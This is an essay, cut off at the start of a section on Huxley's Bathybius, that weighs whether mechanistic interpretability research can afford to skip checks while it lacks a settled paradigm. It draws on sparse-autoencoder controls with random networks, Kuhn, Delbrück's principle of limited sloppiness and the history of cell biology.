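# Whether interpretability research can afford to be sloppy while it lacks a settled paradigm

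## What interpretability studies and what sloppiness means in it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers design the procedure by which a network learns but not what it learns, so a company can sell a system for years without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Researchers have looked inside networks since the 1980s, but the work took its present form after 2012, when deep networks began to succeed in practice. Much of it now aims at safety, in the hope that researchers can find things inside a system, such as deception, that they could not detect from its answers. In the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues report that the field's standards are still evolving and that nobody has rigorously proved its core hypotheses.

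Researchers disagree about how to work without a settled paradigm. Some think the field should explore fast and tolerate mistakes, since careful work is wasted if it rests on the wrong concepts. Others think that uncaught mistakes accumulate and waste years that a quick check would have saved. Which side has the better case depends on what a researcher proposes to leave out, and describing that precisely requires some vocabulary.

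### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. The multipliers are its weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results, which differ from input to input. The network computes them layer by layer, and a single unit in a layer is a neuron. In the simplest case a neuron's activation is

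max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are activations in the layer before, the w's are weights and b is a constant that training also sets. A neuron "fires" when this number is well above zero.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that gave the field much of its vocabulary, describes a neuron that fires for cars. The neuron is in the middle of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Its weights show that wheels in the lower part of the image patch it covers and car windows in the upper part both raise its activation. A simplified version has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −1. A photograph with strong wheels (0.9) and strong windows (0.8) gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, so the neuron fires. A bicycle with equally strong wheels but no car windows gives 0.9 + 0 − 1 = −0.1, so the neuron stays at zero.

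In this example, wheels, windows and cars are features, which are properties of the input that researchers think a network represents internally. The two detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them form a circuit, a small part of a network whose connected components together carry out an identifiable computation. A claim about a circuit is falsifiable because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do.

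In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They also found other "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to unrelated things, including one that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Superposition probably occurs because it lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions (combinations of neurons) at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still tell them apart. A feature is therefore often a direction rather than a single neuron, and reading neurons one at a time will mislead researchers.

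Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known attempt to undo the mixing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the procedure. The researcher collects activations h from one layer of the network under study and trains a second, small network on them. Its first half turns h into a long list of numbers f, much longer than h itself. Its second half tries to rebuild h from f. A typical training target is to make

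‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

small, where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The first term rewards accuracy and the second, weighted by λ, keeps nearly all the entries of f at zero. If all goes well, one entry is active for cars and another for dogs, although both were smeared over the same neurons. A person or a language model then reads the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and writes a description of it. Sharkey and colleagues treat such a description as a hypothesis until somebody has validated it.

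### Whether the field has a paradigm

The excuse for working loosely usually comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that a community accepts as the model for its further work. People use it to judge which problems are worth attacking and what a solution should look like. A field that does not yet have one is preparadigmatic. Its competing schools each start again from the foundations and write partly to refute each other. All facts seem about equally relevant, so people gather whichever are easiest to get, almost at random.

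Kuhn called the resulting literature a "morass". He wrote that casual fact-gatherers seldom had the time or the tools to be critical, so the early natural histories mixed sound observations with others that nobody can now confirm. They also left out details that later turned out to matter. For example, almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it, because the effect seemed mechanical rather than electrical to their writers.

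One school's partial view provided a way out. Some electricians believed that electricity was a fluid. This belief explained the known facts of attraction and repulsion poorly, but it led them to try bottling electricity, which produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then persuaded most of the field. Kuhn described the gain with a line from Francis Bacon: "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." The error Bacon and Kuhn had in mind is a definite belief that people follow up systematically. Unchecked observations are part of the confusion in Kuhn's account, so the line does not justify sloppy work.

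Olah and colleagues applied this picture to interpretability in 2020. They found Kuhn's description "eerily reminiscent" of their own field, which had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge a result. Colleagues from machine learning wanted benchmarks, and those from human-computer interaction wanted tests with users. Their essay, *Zoom In*, proposed natural science as a third model, in which researchers study a network as a biologist studies an organism, make empirical claims about it, and require those claims to be falsifiable. The essay did not argue for low standards, and for one family of neurons, which detect curves, it offered seven separate lines of evidence, including a version of the circuit with every weight set by hand. For its broader claim that the same features appear in different networks, it described the evidence as anecdotal.

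Five years later, Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) argued that interpretability already has a paradigm. Sharkey defines a paradigm as a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution, and says interpretability took all of these from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of how networks of simple units represent things. The concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be superimposed. Interpretability researchers also look for the inputs that excite a neuron most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959, and switch off parts of a network, as neuroscientists do with brain tissue by burning or cooling it.

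Sharkey distinguishes smaller paradigms, called waves, within this inherited one. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021, when showing that networks contain interpretable structure was enough to count as a contribution. Polysemantic neurons led to a crisis that Sharkey considers needless, since neuroscientists had known of neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with the theory of superposition and soon took up sparse autoencoders. By 2025 it had its own anomalies. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, small dictionaries missed features while large ones split them, and practical results were mixed. Sharkey saw this as a second crisis, and saw a possible third wave in parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey, whose team works on that method, concedes that it had not yet been shown to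 work at scale. Sharkey also concedes that interpretability could quite validly count as preparadigmatic if it is seen as part of machine learning rather than neuroscience.

In the replies to the post, a reader with a background in neuroscience thought some of the parallels were superficial, because nearly every science experiments by turning a part up or down to see what happens. Adam Shai suspected that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mostly mean that the field has no good paradigm at present, and asked how the distinction should change what a typical researcher does. Another commenter proposed dropping the technical term and saying "mech interp lacks good paradigms". Someone else wanted to keep a single word, because fields without a good paradigm have enough in common to call for their own way of doing research. Sharkey, answering Shai, was not sure that the question had much bearing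 on what researchers should do.

All parties agree that the central concepts are unsatisfactory, and the situation in 2026 is not much better. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four common families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none met all three criteria. Sharkey's argument has some bearing on whether the lack of a paradigm excuses sloppiness. Researchers could plead that there was no accepted control to run if interpretability had to invent its standards from nothing, but that excuse is weak if the field inherited them, at least for checks that a neighbouring science has used for decades. Although *Zoom In* described the field as lacking a paradigm, it had already measured its curve detectors against the standards of neuroscience.

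### Five kinds of sloppiness

Sloppiness here means leaving out checks, controls or precise definitions that the researcher could have supplied, in order to move faster. A researcher who omits a test that nobody has thought of yet may well be wrong, but is not sloppy. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists common pitfalls of the field. Those pitfalls, along with a few complaints from elsewhere, fall into five kinds.

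The first kind of sloppiness is loose concepts, which everybody admits to. The usual example is "feature". *Zoom In* defines it in its glossary as a scalar function of the input, meaning anything that assigns a number to each input. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects the related behaviour. Many things that fit the older definition don't fit the newer one. Sharkey and colleagues grant that satisfactory formal definitions are hard to find, and add that "even confused concepts can be pragmatically useful".

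Leaving out a control, a comparison case in which the claimed effect should be absent, is a different kind of sloppiness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took open language models from the Pythia family, replaced the learned weights with random ones, and trained sparse autoencoders on the result. These randomized models had learned nothing, so there should have been no learned features to find. Yet in many settings the autoencoders scored about as well as those from trained models, both on rebuilding the activations and on automatic ratings of how interpretable the entries were. A high rating alone is therefore poor evidence that a method has found what a network learned.

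The control shows researchers which scores to trust, and it does not invalidate the method. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, repeated the comparison on one Pythia model. The autoencoders from the trained network scored clearly higher on most measures but only slightly higher on the automatic interpretability rating, and on one measure the random network scored higher. Even the clear differences need careful interpretation, because a simple classifier applied directly to the activations, without an autoencoder, reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one. Part of the gap therefore existed before the autoencoders were applied.

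Another kind of sloppiness is relying on few or hand-picked examples, such as the ten inputs that best fit a claim about a neuron, or the one task on which the method worked. Lan and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list of pitfalls, and advise testing on random or complete data and reporting the negative cases. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn pointed out that Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope would still be good evidence even if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things without reporting them, since neither chance nor a flaw in the lens could have produced so much structure. This defence works for patterns that striking, but not for a neuron that seems to respond more strongly to legal documents in eight cases out of ten.

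Overclaiming is easiest to see in activation patching, a standard way of finding circuits. The researcher runs the network on a corrupted prompt, copies in one component's activation from a run on the original prompt, and measures how much of the right answer comes back. A large recovery suggests that the component matters. But Lan and colleagues note that the choice of measure, such as raw output scores or probabilities, can reverse the ranking of components, and that corrupted prompts can push the network into states it never otherwise enters. The experiment may show only that the component restores the answer under one measure, even when the paper's title claims to have found the mechanism. Similarly, if adding a direction to the activations makes a model refuse requests, the model may still represent refusal in other ways too.

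The last kind of sloppiness is leaving whole failed attempts unreported, so the next group repeats them. Readers can't detect this from any single paper. Lan and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers do share knowledge of such failures, but in chat servers, forum threads and private correspondence, where outsiders seldom find it. Reporting a failure can take just a sentence, as when Olah and Jermyn mention a change to the training of their sparse autoencoders that looked promising in the summary numbers, until they inspected the features and saw that the numbers were misleading.

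People who defend sloppiness tend to defend one kind but get credit, or blame, for defending all five. For example, Shai commented under Sharkey's post that researchers have been quite sloppy with words like feature, representation and circuit, and that this is "totally excusable and arguably even a good idea" given how little anyone understands. Shai limited the excuse to "these particular things", and added that people who use the words loosely still tend to assume that a representation counts only if it plays a part in the mechanism. That is why their papers contain interventions, which check the claim even though the vocabulary is loose. The reason for tolerating loose words is that nobody can yet supply the right definitions. That reason doesn't excuse leaving out a comparison with a random network, which anyone who can train a sparse autoencoder can also set up.

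These kinds of sloppiness affect one another in practice. Without an agreed meaning for "feature", it is hard to say what a random network should lack, because an autoencoder may still pick up structure from the real text the network receives. Heap and colleagues therefore ask for measures of how abstract a feature is, as well as routine random baselines. Vague concepts make controls harder to design and interpret, which is a reason to run more of them.

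### Random and systematic error

The harm from a missing check depends on the kind of error that goes undetected. Random errors come from chance and usually disappear when someone repeats the study, while systematic errors are built into the method and recur each time. If a measurement equals the truth plus a fixed bias plus noise, averaging n independent repetitions shrinks the typical noise by a factor of √n but doesn't change the bias.

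Suppose a researcher tests a proposed circuit on twelve prompts that happen to be easy. That is random error, and the next person to try fresh prompts will probably expose it. Suppose another researcher takes high automatic ratings as proof that a sparse autoencoder has found learned features. That is bias, because the method gives high ratings to random networks too. Repeating the test will produce high ratings again and make the false conclusion look more secure, and error bars won't reveal the problem because they measure only random error. Olah and Jermyn complain of papers that define a metric, claim that it tracks some property of interest, and then measure it with great rigour, error bars included. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science", Richard Feynman's name for work that copies the outward forms of science.

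Of the five kinds of sloppiness, small samples mostly cause random error, while hand-picking and missing controls cause systematic error. Unreported failures are harder to notice, because they can bias the literature even when no single study is biased. This happens if twenty groups each run an honest small study and only the two that got positive results by chance publish. Researchers who rely on later work to correct the field's mistakes are therefore assuming that its errors are random and that its failures will become known.

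### When sloppiness is affordable

Sloppiness is acceptable when the skipped checks would have set research back more than the errors they would have caught. Checks take up researchers' time and computing power, and a researcher may drop a good idea because checking it would take another month. An error mainly wastes the work that other people base on a false result before somebody discovers the mistake. With estimates of how often a check catches an error and how much work depends on the result, researchers can even turn this comparison into a numerical rule.

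Under this definition, the question has to be asked about a particular check on a particular result, so "interpretability can afford to be sloppy" is too coarse to be true or false as it stands. An author who skips a check saves an afternoon, but the months lost to a wrong result are other people's, so the author's own sense of what was worth checking is a poor guide to which checks the field can do without.

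Two awkward cases test these terms. In the first, a researcher spends an afternoon on one neuron and posts a note saying that they looked at five inputs, ran no control, and could not make sense of two other neurons, but guess that this one detects legal language. Sharkey's post carries a similar caveat, giving its "epistemic status" as "vague and handwavy". The note is sloppy in having no control and few examples, but it does not overclaim, and it reports its failures. Readers can see how weak the evidence is, and few will build on it without checking for themselves, so the omissions are probably acceptable. That holds only as long as the caveats are repeated wherever the result is cited. When a later paper cites the note as having found a legal-language neuron, the later paper is overclaiming.

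The second case is a polished paper with precise definitions, thousands of examples, ten repetitions, error bars and a candid paragraph on what failed, but no random network for comparison. Its tone and effort are careful, but it is sloppy on one count under the definition if the authors could have run that control. If the paper is recent, they could have, because the reference that Lan and colleagues give for testing methods against random models dates from 2018. Without the control, the results may contain systematic error, which the ten repetitions cannot reveal. More people will build on this paper than on the afternoon's note because it looks finished, so its one omission can easily do more harm than all of the note's omissions.

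## The case for exploring fast and tolerating errors

People who favour speed claim that researchers in a young field learn more from many rough attempts than from a few careful ones, and that this benefit outweighs the extra mistakes. They don't have to defend that polished paper to make this claim. The argument depends on five premises, some better supported than others.

Olah and Jermyn supply the first three premises and part of the last, but they don't draw the conclusion. They write about qualitative research, where the result is a pattern someone sees rather than a number. They consider it a form of rigour, and suspect that rigour in a young science involves much more of it than people from mature sciences expect. They also want researchers to measure things where appropriate, so it would be a misreading to cite their essay as permission to skip checks.

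### Premise 1: The right hypotheses are not yet on the table

A physicist in the 1800s could have compared every available explanation of how the Sun produces energy and still missed the answer, because nobody knew about nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability may be in a similar position, since even the idea that a network has features is open to dispute. The first job in such a field is to find out which hypotheses are worth considering. Spectral lines, the pattern of colours that identifies a chemical element, were striking long before Niels Bohr connected them to electron orbits and made their study quantitative.

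The history of caloric suggests that careful work with today's concepts can be useful even if those concepts turn out to be wrong. Caloric was a supposed weightless substance that repelled itself and made things hot. Tom Henighan discusses it in the April 2024 instalment of *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes by the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. The theory could explain many, perhaps most, of the heat measurements of its day. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, reasoning purely from caloric, worked out the cycle that still underlies the theory of heat engines, and his analysis led thirty years later towards the second law of thermodynamics. Calorists also corrected Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Henighan hopes that work on superposition will be similarly useful even if the hypothesis turns out to be false.

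A defender of speed can reply that care did not overturn the caloric theory of heat. Henighan invites readers to design an experiment that would refute the theory, then to imagine doing so without knowing that heat is the motion of particles. More precise measurements of heat flow would not have been enough, because caloric theory accounted for heat flow well. Somebody had to think of the rival theory. The defender is right about that, and careful measurement may well be a slow way to find a missing hypothesis. But Carnot's work was worth doing carefully even before the right hypothesis arrived.

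### Premise 2: Standard tests only choose among hypotheses already stated

Physicists might set up a gravitational-wave experiment to test general relativity against one particular rival theory. Olah and Jermyn point out that this makes sense because the physicists have good reason to think that one of a few candidate theories is true. The physicists can then look for a single measurement on which the candidates disagree. If the true theory isn't among the candidates, the same procedure can decisively favor one false theory over another.

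Suppose two researchers disagree about a neuron. One thinks it detects legal language and the other thinks it detects medical language. They show the network 100 contracts and 100 medical reports, and the neuron fires on 80 of the contracts and 10 of the reports. Bayes' rule gives the new odds between the two hypotheses as

P(legal | data) / P(medical | data) = [P(data | legal) / P(data | medical)] × [P(legal) / P(medical)]

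and the result favours "legal" overwhelmingly. In fact the neuron detects numbered paragraphs, which contracts usually have and medical reports usually lack. That hypothesis appears nowhere in the formula, and another thousand documents of the same two types would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

However, many checks don't require a rival hypothesis. A control, for example, can lead researchers to new hypotheses. Heap and colleagues were surprised to find that sparse autoencoders scored well on networks with random weights, and they proposed two explanations. Text may already contain many overlapping sparse features, which a random network largely preserves, or the network may amplify or even create such structure. They used small artificial models to show that both explanations were plausible.

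They did not settle which one is right, so a defender of speed can reply that a control may show that something is wrong with an interpretation, but somebody still has to explore to find a better one. That is true, and it is a reason to explore after running the control. The premise holds for tests that compare one stated hypothesis with another, but it gives no reason to skip controls, which are among the better sources of surprises.

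### Premise 3: Early metrics may measure the wrong thing precisely

Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small datasets that have the same averages, spread and correlation but look nothing alike on a graph. Olah and Jermyn use it to show how much a single number can leave out. Researchers in mature fields have learned which numbers to trust and how each can mislead, but interpretability researchers have not had time to. Olah and Jermyn suspect that researchers rely on summary numbers anyway, partly because a familiar format is easy to defend, since someone who presents a line plot with error bars seems, at worst, to be doing ordinary science.

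Their own team's work provides an example. The usual penalty for training a sparse autoencoder, λ Σ fᵢ, makes the active entries smaller than they should be. Researchers call this shrinkage. The February instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt by Jermyn and three colleagues to prevent it. They replaced the penalty on each entry f with

(A/B) tanh(B f)

where A and B are constants and tanh is a curve that rises from zero and levels off at 1. If A and B are both 1, an entry of 0.1 costs about 0.1, just as it would under the old penalty with λ = 1. An entry of 5 costs only about 1, where it used to cost 5. The new penalty therefore still pushes weak entries towards zero but has almost no effect on the size of strong ones.

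With the same number of active entries, the rebuilt activations preserved more of the network's performance, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced this to entries that were active too often, in the worst cases more than 10% of the time. They varied A and B widely and tried several small changes to the autoencoder, but nothing helped, and they put the method aside.

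The researchers never found out why the tanh penalty failed. Perhaps the old penalty kept entries from firing too often because it also penalised strong activations. Under the simplest version of this theory, a heavy enough tanh penalty should also have removed the overactive entries, but it did not.

A researcher's eye may be no more reliable than a metric. Someone who hopes to find meaningful features, and scrolls through the inputs that activate them most, will usually find a few. Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". They argue that researchers should use both, developing metrics from observation and treating them with a good deal of scepticism at first. This is roughly what happened with the tanh penalty, where the team saw that something was wrong by looking at the features and located the problem by counting how often each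 entry fired.

The example is awkward support for speed, though, because the metric was the quick method and reading through features was the slow one. That reading was an early check, and it kept the team from adopting a method that only seemed better. The April notes show the same tension. By then the team was adjusting its training procedure to lower the training loss, the quantity that the autoencoder minimises, and was generally pleased with any change that consistently lowered it by 1%. The researchers acknowledged that this loss was not what they ultimately cared about, and warned that its connection with the usefulness of features was imperfect and might break down at a large enough scale. Somebody therefore still had to inspect the features. If early metrics are untrustworthy, researchers have to spend more time checking them.

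### Premise 4: More attempts bring more chances to meet the right concept

If nobody knows what the right concept is, the number of ideas a field tries matters a great deal. Suppose 2% of the ideas researchers try are right. A careful group that tests 50 ideas in a year can expect one of them to be right, while a fast group that skips most checks and tests 100 can expect two.

But the fast group also has to recognise the right ideas. Suppose that right ideas always look promising, while wrong ideas look promising 10% of the time after a rough test and 2% of the time after a careful one. The careful group ends the year with about two promising ideas, one of them right. The fast group ends it with about twelve, two of them right. If it publishes all twelve, another researcher who builds on one of them has a one-in-six chance of having picked a right idea.

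The fast group can do better by going back to its twelve promising ideas and giving each the careful test it skipped. This eliminates about eight of the wrong ones, leaving two right ideas and two wrong ones. The group then has twice as many results as the careful group, and they are just as reliable. The figures are invented, and the advantage shrinks if rough tests also discard right ideas. Still, the example shows that the fast group gains by not carefully testing the 88 ideas that looked unpromising, though it has to test the other twelve before anyone else builds on them.

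Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called in 2025 for a "pragmatic" interpretability that ties projects to measurable tasks with a practical purpose. One commenter replied that nobody can justify the most important breakthroughs this way in advance. The commenter argued that Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it, and that the same is true of Darwin and evolution. Researchers who consider only projects they expect to be useful within ten years would have passed over both. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest improvements.

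David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, makes the case for curiosity with a story about Galileo (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). In Bau's telling, Galileo improved the newly invented telescope in 1609 and showed the Venetian senate that it could reveal ships hours before anyone could see them unaided. The senators doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, because Galileo had long wrestled with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope might help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the story to include more about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

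The reader's correction makes Galileo a more useful example. He could not have told the senate what he would see in the sky or what anyone would gain from it, but he had a question that an observation could help settle. Researchers who want to choose a question without promising a benefit can cite him, Newton and Darwin. But these examples don't justify leaving out a control once there is a result to test.

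### Premise 5: Large, real effects survive rough handling

Small samples and crude instruments matter less when an effect is enormous. Olah and Jermyn make this idea precise with what they call the signal of structure. This is any structure in a qualitative observation that cannot be an artefact of the measurement or have come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what. They compare it to statistical significance, which measures whether data fit a particular prediction better than chance would. The signal of structure requires no prediction, because the pattern is so intricate that chance is not a serious explanation.

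Besides Robert Hooke's cells, they mention DeepDream, which alters a picture to strengthen a network's existing responses to it until elaborate shapes appear. Random noise could not produce such shapes, so they must reflect something inside the network. The weights that connect curve detectors in InceptionV1 also form a pattern too complex to be noise, though people can argue about what it means. Ordinary measurements can show this kind of structure too, such as the remarkably regular way in which the performance of neural networks improves with scale.

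The condition about other sources is hard to meet. Saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of a photograph influenced a network's answer, often look highly structured. Olah and Jermyn warn that with some methods the structure comes mostly from the photograph. A map that neatly outlines a dog may show only that the photograph contains a dog with clear edges. They conclude that structure cannot give any confidence in such a case, and that researchers need another argument or experiment. An obvious experiment is to make the same map with a network whose weights are random. If the dog's outline still appears, the network did not have to learn anything to produce it. Meeting Olah and Jermyn's condition therefore requires a control whenever the object under study is a network together with its input.

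The same problem arises with language models, and Heap and colleagues' experiments show how a pair of controls can deal with it. They scored each description of an autoencoder entry by having a language model use it to judge whether a marked word activated the entry. The first control replaced the learned weights with random ones, which hardly changed the scores in the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters. The second kept the learned weights but replaced the numerical code for each word with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. Good scores on this measure therefore depended on consistent input from the text and hardly at all on what the network had learned.

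Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks only when they also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. In the random networks, entries tended to respond to one or a few words at every layer. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The rough methods had preserved real structure, but the automatic ratings could not distinguish it from structure that was already in the text.

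Among the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably worse than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Someone who ran the control only on the smallest model to save time might have wrongly concluded that the ratings were safe to use on large ones.

A defender of speed can fairly reply that Olah and Jermyn never meant the principle to cover averages of automatic ratings. They reserve it for patterns far too strong to be due to chance, and they think interpretability, unlike mature fields, still has many of these to find. That is plausible, and it makes rough exploration a sensible way to start. But even if real effects show up despite rough methods, systematic errors show up just as well, so a pattern that shows up may not be real. The principle also becomes less useful as a field matures, because people notice the most obvious patterns first.

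### Delbrück's principle of limited sloppiness

The best-known slogan in favour of sloppiness comes from Max Delbrück, a physicist who helped found molecular biology. In a 1978 Caltech oral history, he recalled coining it as a casual remark at a meeting on photoreactivation, the recovery of bacteria and viruses from ultraviolet damage when they are exposed to visible light. Many scientists, including Delbrück, had exposed such organisms to ultraviolet light and counted the survivors. He was amazed that they had all missed such a striking effect. They had missed it because they were careful and always worked under the same light. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco were a little less consistent about where they put their plates, so some plates got more light than others and the survivor counts differed greatly.

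While the light was constant, its effect was a fixed bias that repeating the experiment could not reveal. Moving the plates about made the effect visible as a difference between measurements. A researcher who suspected light could have varied it deliberately, but slight sloppiness also varies conditions that nobody has thought of, which is useful when the right hypothesis is missing. National Academies Press' biographical memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* presents the principle as a witty explanation of how important ideas emerge from experiments without rigorous controls.

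Delbrück's explanation also sets an upper limit on sloppiness. Researchers who are too sloppy never get reproducible results and can't draw any conclusions. Those who are only slightly sloppy see something startling, ask what they did differently, and can identify the cause if they happened to change just one thing. Suppose light raises a plate's count from 50 to 100. The difference is obvious if two plates handled alike usually agree to within five, but nobody will notice it if careless handling already makes the counts swing between 20 and 200.

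Dulbecco's recollection, recorded in 2005 for Web of Stories, shows how much routine care the discovery required. The laboratory always prepared two identical plates for each measurement, to guard against mistakes. Dulbecco noticed that the two agreed when the viruses were undamaged and disagreed when they had been exposed to ultraviolet light. He suspected temperature, tested it and ruled it out. Then he noticed the fluorescent lamp above the bench where the plates were stacked, and compared plates kept in the light with plates kept in the dark. His published account is slightly different. *Experiments on photoreactivation of bacteriophages inactivated with ultraviolet radiation* reports that plates left under the lamp for several hours showed more surviving virus than similar plates kept in darkness, and that this accident happened shortly after Kelner's discovery became known, so Dulbecco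 already had a hypothesis to try. In both accounts, he could notice the effect only because he had comparison plates.

The same uncontrolled lighting could have led to a false finding. Salvador Luria, with whom Dulbecco worked, had been studying another kind of recovery, in which damaged viruses revive when several of them infect the same bacterium. When Luria saw the new data, he feared that light had caused his result too. They had to repeat the experiments with and without light to establish that Luria's effect was real and separate from the new one.

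Interpretability has had at least one lucky accident of this type. Some entries of a sparse autoencoder stop responding to anything during training, and "ghost grads" is a technique for reviving them. In February 2024 Anthropic reported that a bug had caused its program to treat every entry as dead at the start of training and apply the technique to all of them. The researchers could tell that the bug had helped because they ran the same training without it and got worse results. They also said that ghost grads had made little difference in early tests on larger models, and by April the team had stopped using the technique, having seen no improvement in loss.

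Delbrück did not think much of the principle of limited sloppiness as a guide to method, because it is hard to say what "limited" means. Kelner was furious at the suggestion that he had been sloppy, and with some reason, since he had persistently investigated the unexplained variation between his plates when his job was to do something else. When the interviewer asked Delbrück whether he encouraged limited sloppiness in students, he answered that most of them were too sloppy anyway, so he had to encourage them to limit it.

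## What the history of naturalist biology shows

The older work of naturalists provides a broader argument for working loosely than Delbrück's story of laboratory scientists who varied one thing by accident. Naturalists described and collected living things long before they had theories to explain them or statistics to test their claims, and some of biology's central concepts, including the cell, came from that work. If interpretability is at the same stage, its researchers should describe and collect first and expect the concepts to follow.

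This is an argument for observing without a theory. It supports sloppiness only if the naturalists also skipped checks they could have made and little harm resulted. The cases of Hooke's cells, Schwann's cell theory and Huxley's Bathybius differ on both points.

### Who compares networks with organisms

Olah and colleagues describe their research as a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning". They recall that the microscope saw little use in science for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one. Some interpretability researchers worry that other scientists find their work too qualitative, and Olah and colleagues reply that the discovery of cells was also qualitative.

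Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the comparison in philosophical terms. Because nobody designs what networks learn, they write, "we approach them as naturalists studying a complex system". They call interpretability a strange science because its researchers know every weight and can compute every output, yet still don't understand the whole. Researchers have to posit the unseen features that would explain a network's behaviour, as physicists did with subatomic particles. This differs from natural history, where researchers could see the organisms they studied.

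*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the history of biology to encourage interpretability researchers. It argues that living things must have looked just as incomprehensible to the pioneers of genetics and molecular biology as neural networks do now, so present confusion is no reason to give up. But the paper also predicts that fully interpreting a neural network will take about as much effort as interpreting a biological one.

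### Hooke's cells

Hooke's *Micrographia* appeared in 1665 and contained sixty detailed observations. In thin slices of cork, Hooke saw many tiny pores and named them cells, from the Latin for a small room. He had no theory of what they did. They were the empty walls of dead plant cells. His microscope was too weak to show what living cells have inside, so he did not think of them as alive.

Hooke's observation was correct, and anyone with a good lens could check it by cutting another slice of cork. It then took 174 years, better microscopes and many more observations to get from his book to Schwann's cell theory.

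In the same book, Hooke examined a bluish mould on leather, found no seeds, and wrongly suggested that heat had generated it from non-living matter. His lens was weak, so failing to see seeds was poor evidence that there were none. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, whose lenses magnified up to 270 times, soon found evidence against spontaneous generation. The idea persisted, though, and the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel still thought a version of it conceivable in 1865. Hooke's mistake probably did little damage, because most of his contemporaries already believed in spontaneous generation.

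Hooke also checked other people's work. When Leeuwenhoek reported in 1676 that he had seen tiny moving creatures, others thought it unlikely, and Hooke was the first to confirm it.

### Schwann's crystallising cells

In 1839 Theodor Schwann extended Matthias Schleiden's conclusions about plants to animals. Olah and colleagues quote a summary of Schwann's theory in three claims: the cell is the basic unit of living things, it is both an entity in its own right and a building block, and new cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two. Olah and colleagues call the third "horribly wrong", and take the episode to show that stating a strong claim is worthwhile even if it may be false.

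Robert Remak exposed the error by following cells as they developed. He saw red blood cells from chicken embryos at various stages of division, and found that a frog's egg begins to divide immediately after fertilisation. He published his case against free formation in 1852, and in 1855 Rudolf Virchow stated the correction in its famous form, that every cell comes from a cell. The mistake had therefore lasted thirteen to sixteen years. The right hypothesis was available all that time, because Barthélemy Dumortier had already described cells dividing in two. Meanwhile, an English translation in 1847 brought the crystal account to new readers.

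It is hard to estimate how much work the crystal account misdirected, but it did little damage to cell theory itself. The other two claims don't depend on how cells form, so biologists could replace the third without starting again. Olah and colleagues' defence of bold claims is therefore most convincing when an author states the claims separately, so that readers can tell which would still hold if another proved false.

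In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, complains that interpretability researchers study a finished model and then make up a pleasing story about what each part is for. A part may be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that does nothing. Saphra uses the comparison with biology to argue that researchers should also study how a model develops, by repeating their analysis on copies saved during training. This extra check adds very little work.

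### Huxley's Bathybius

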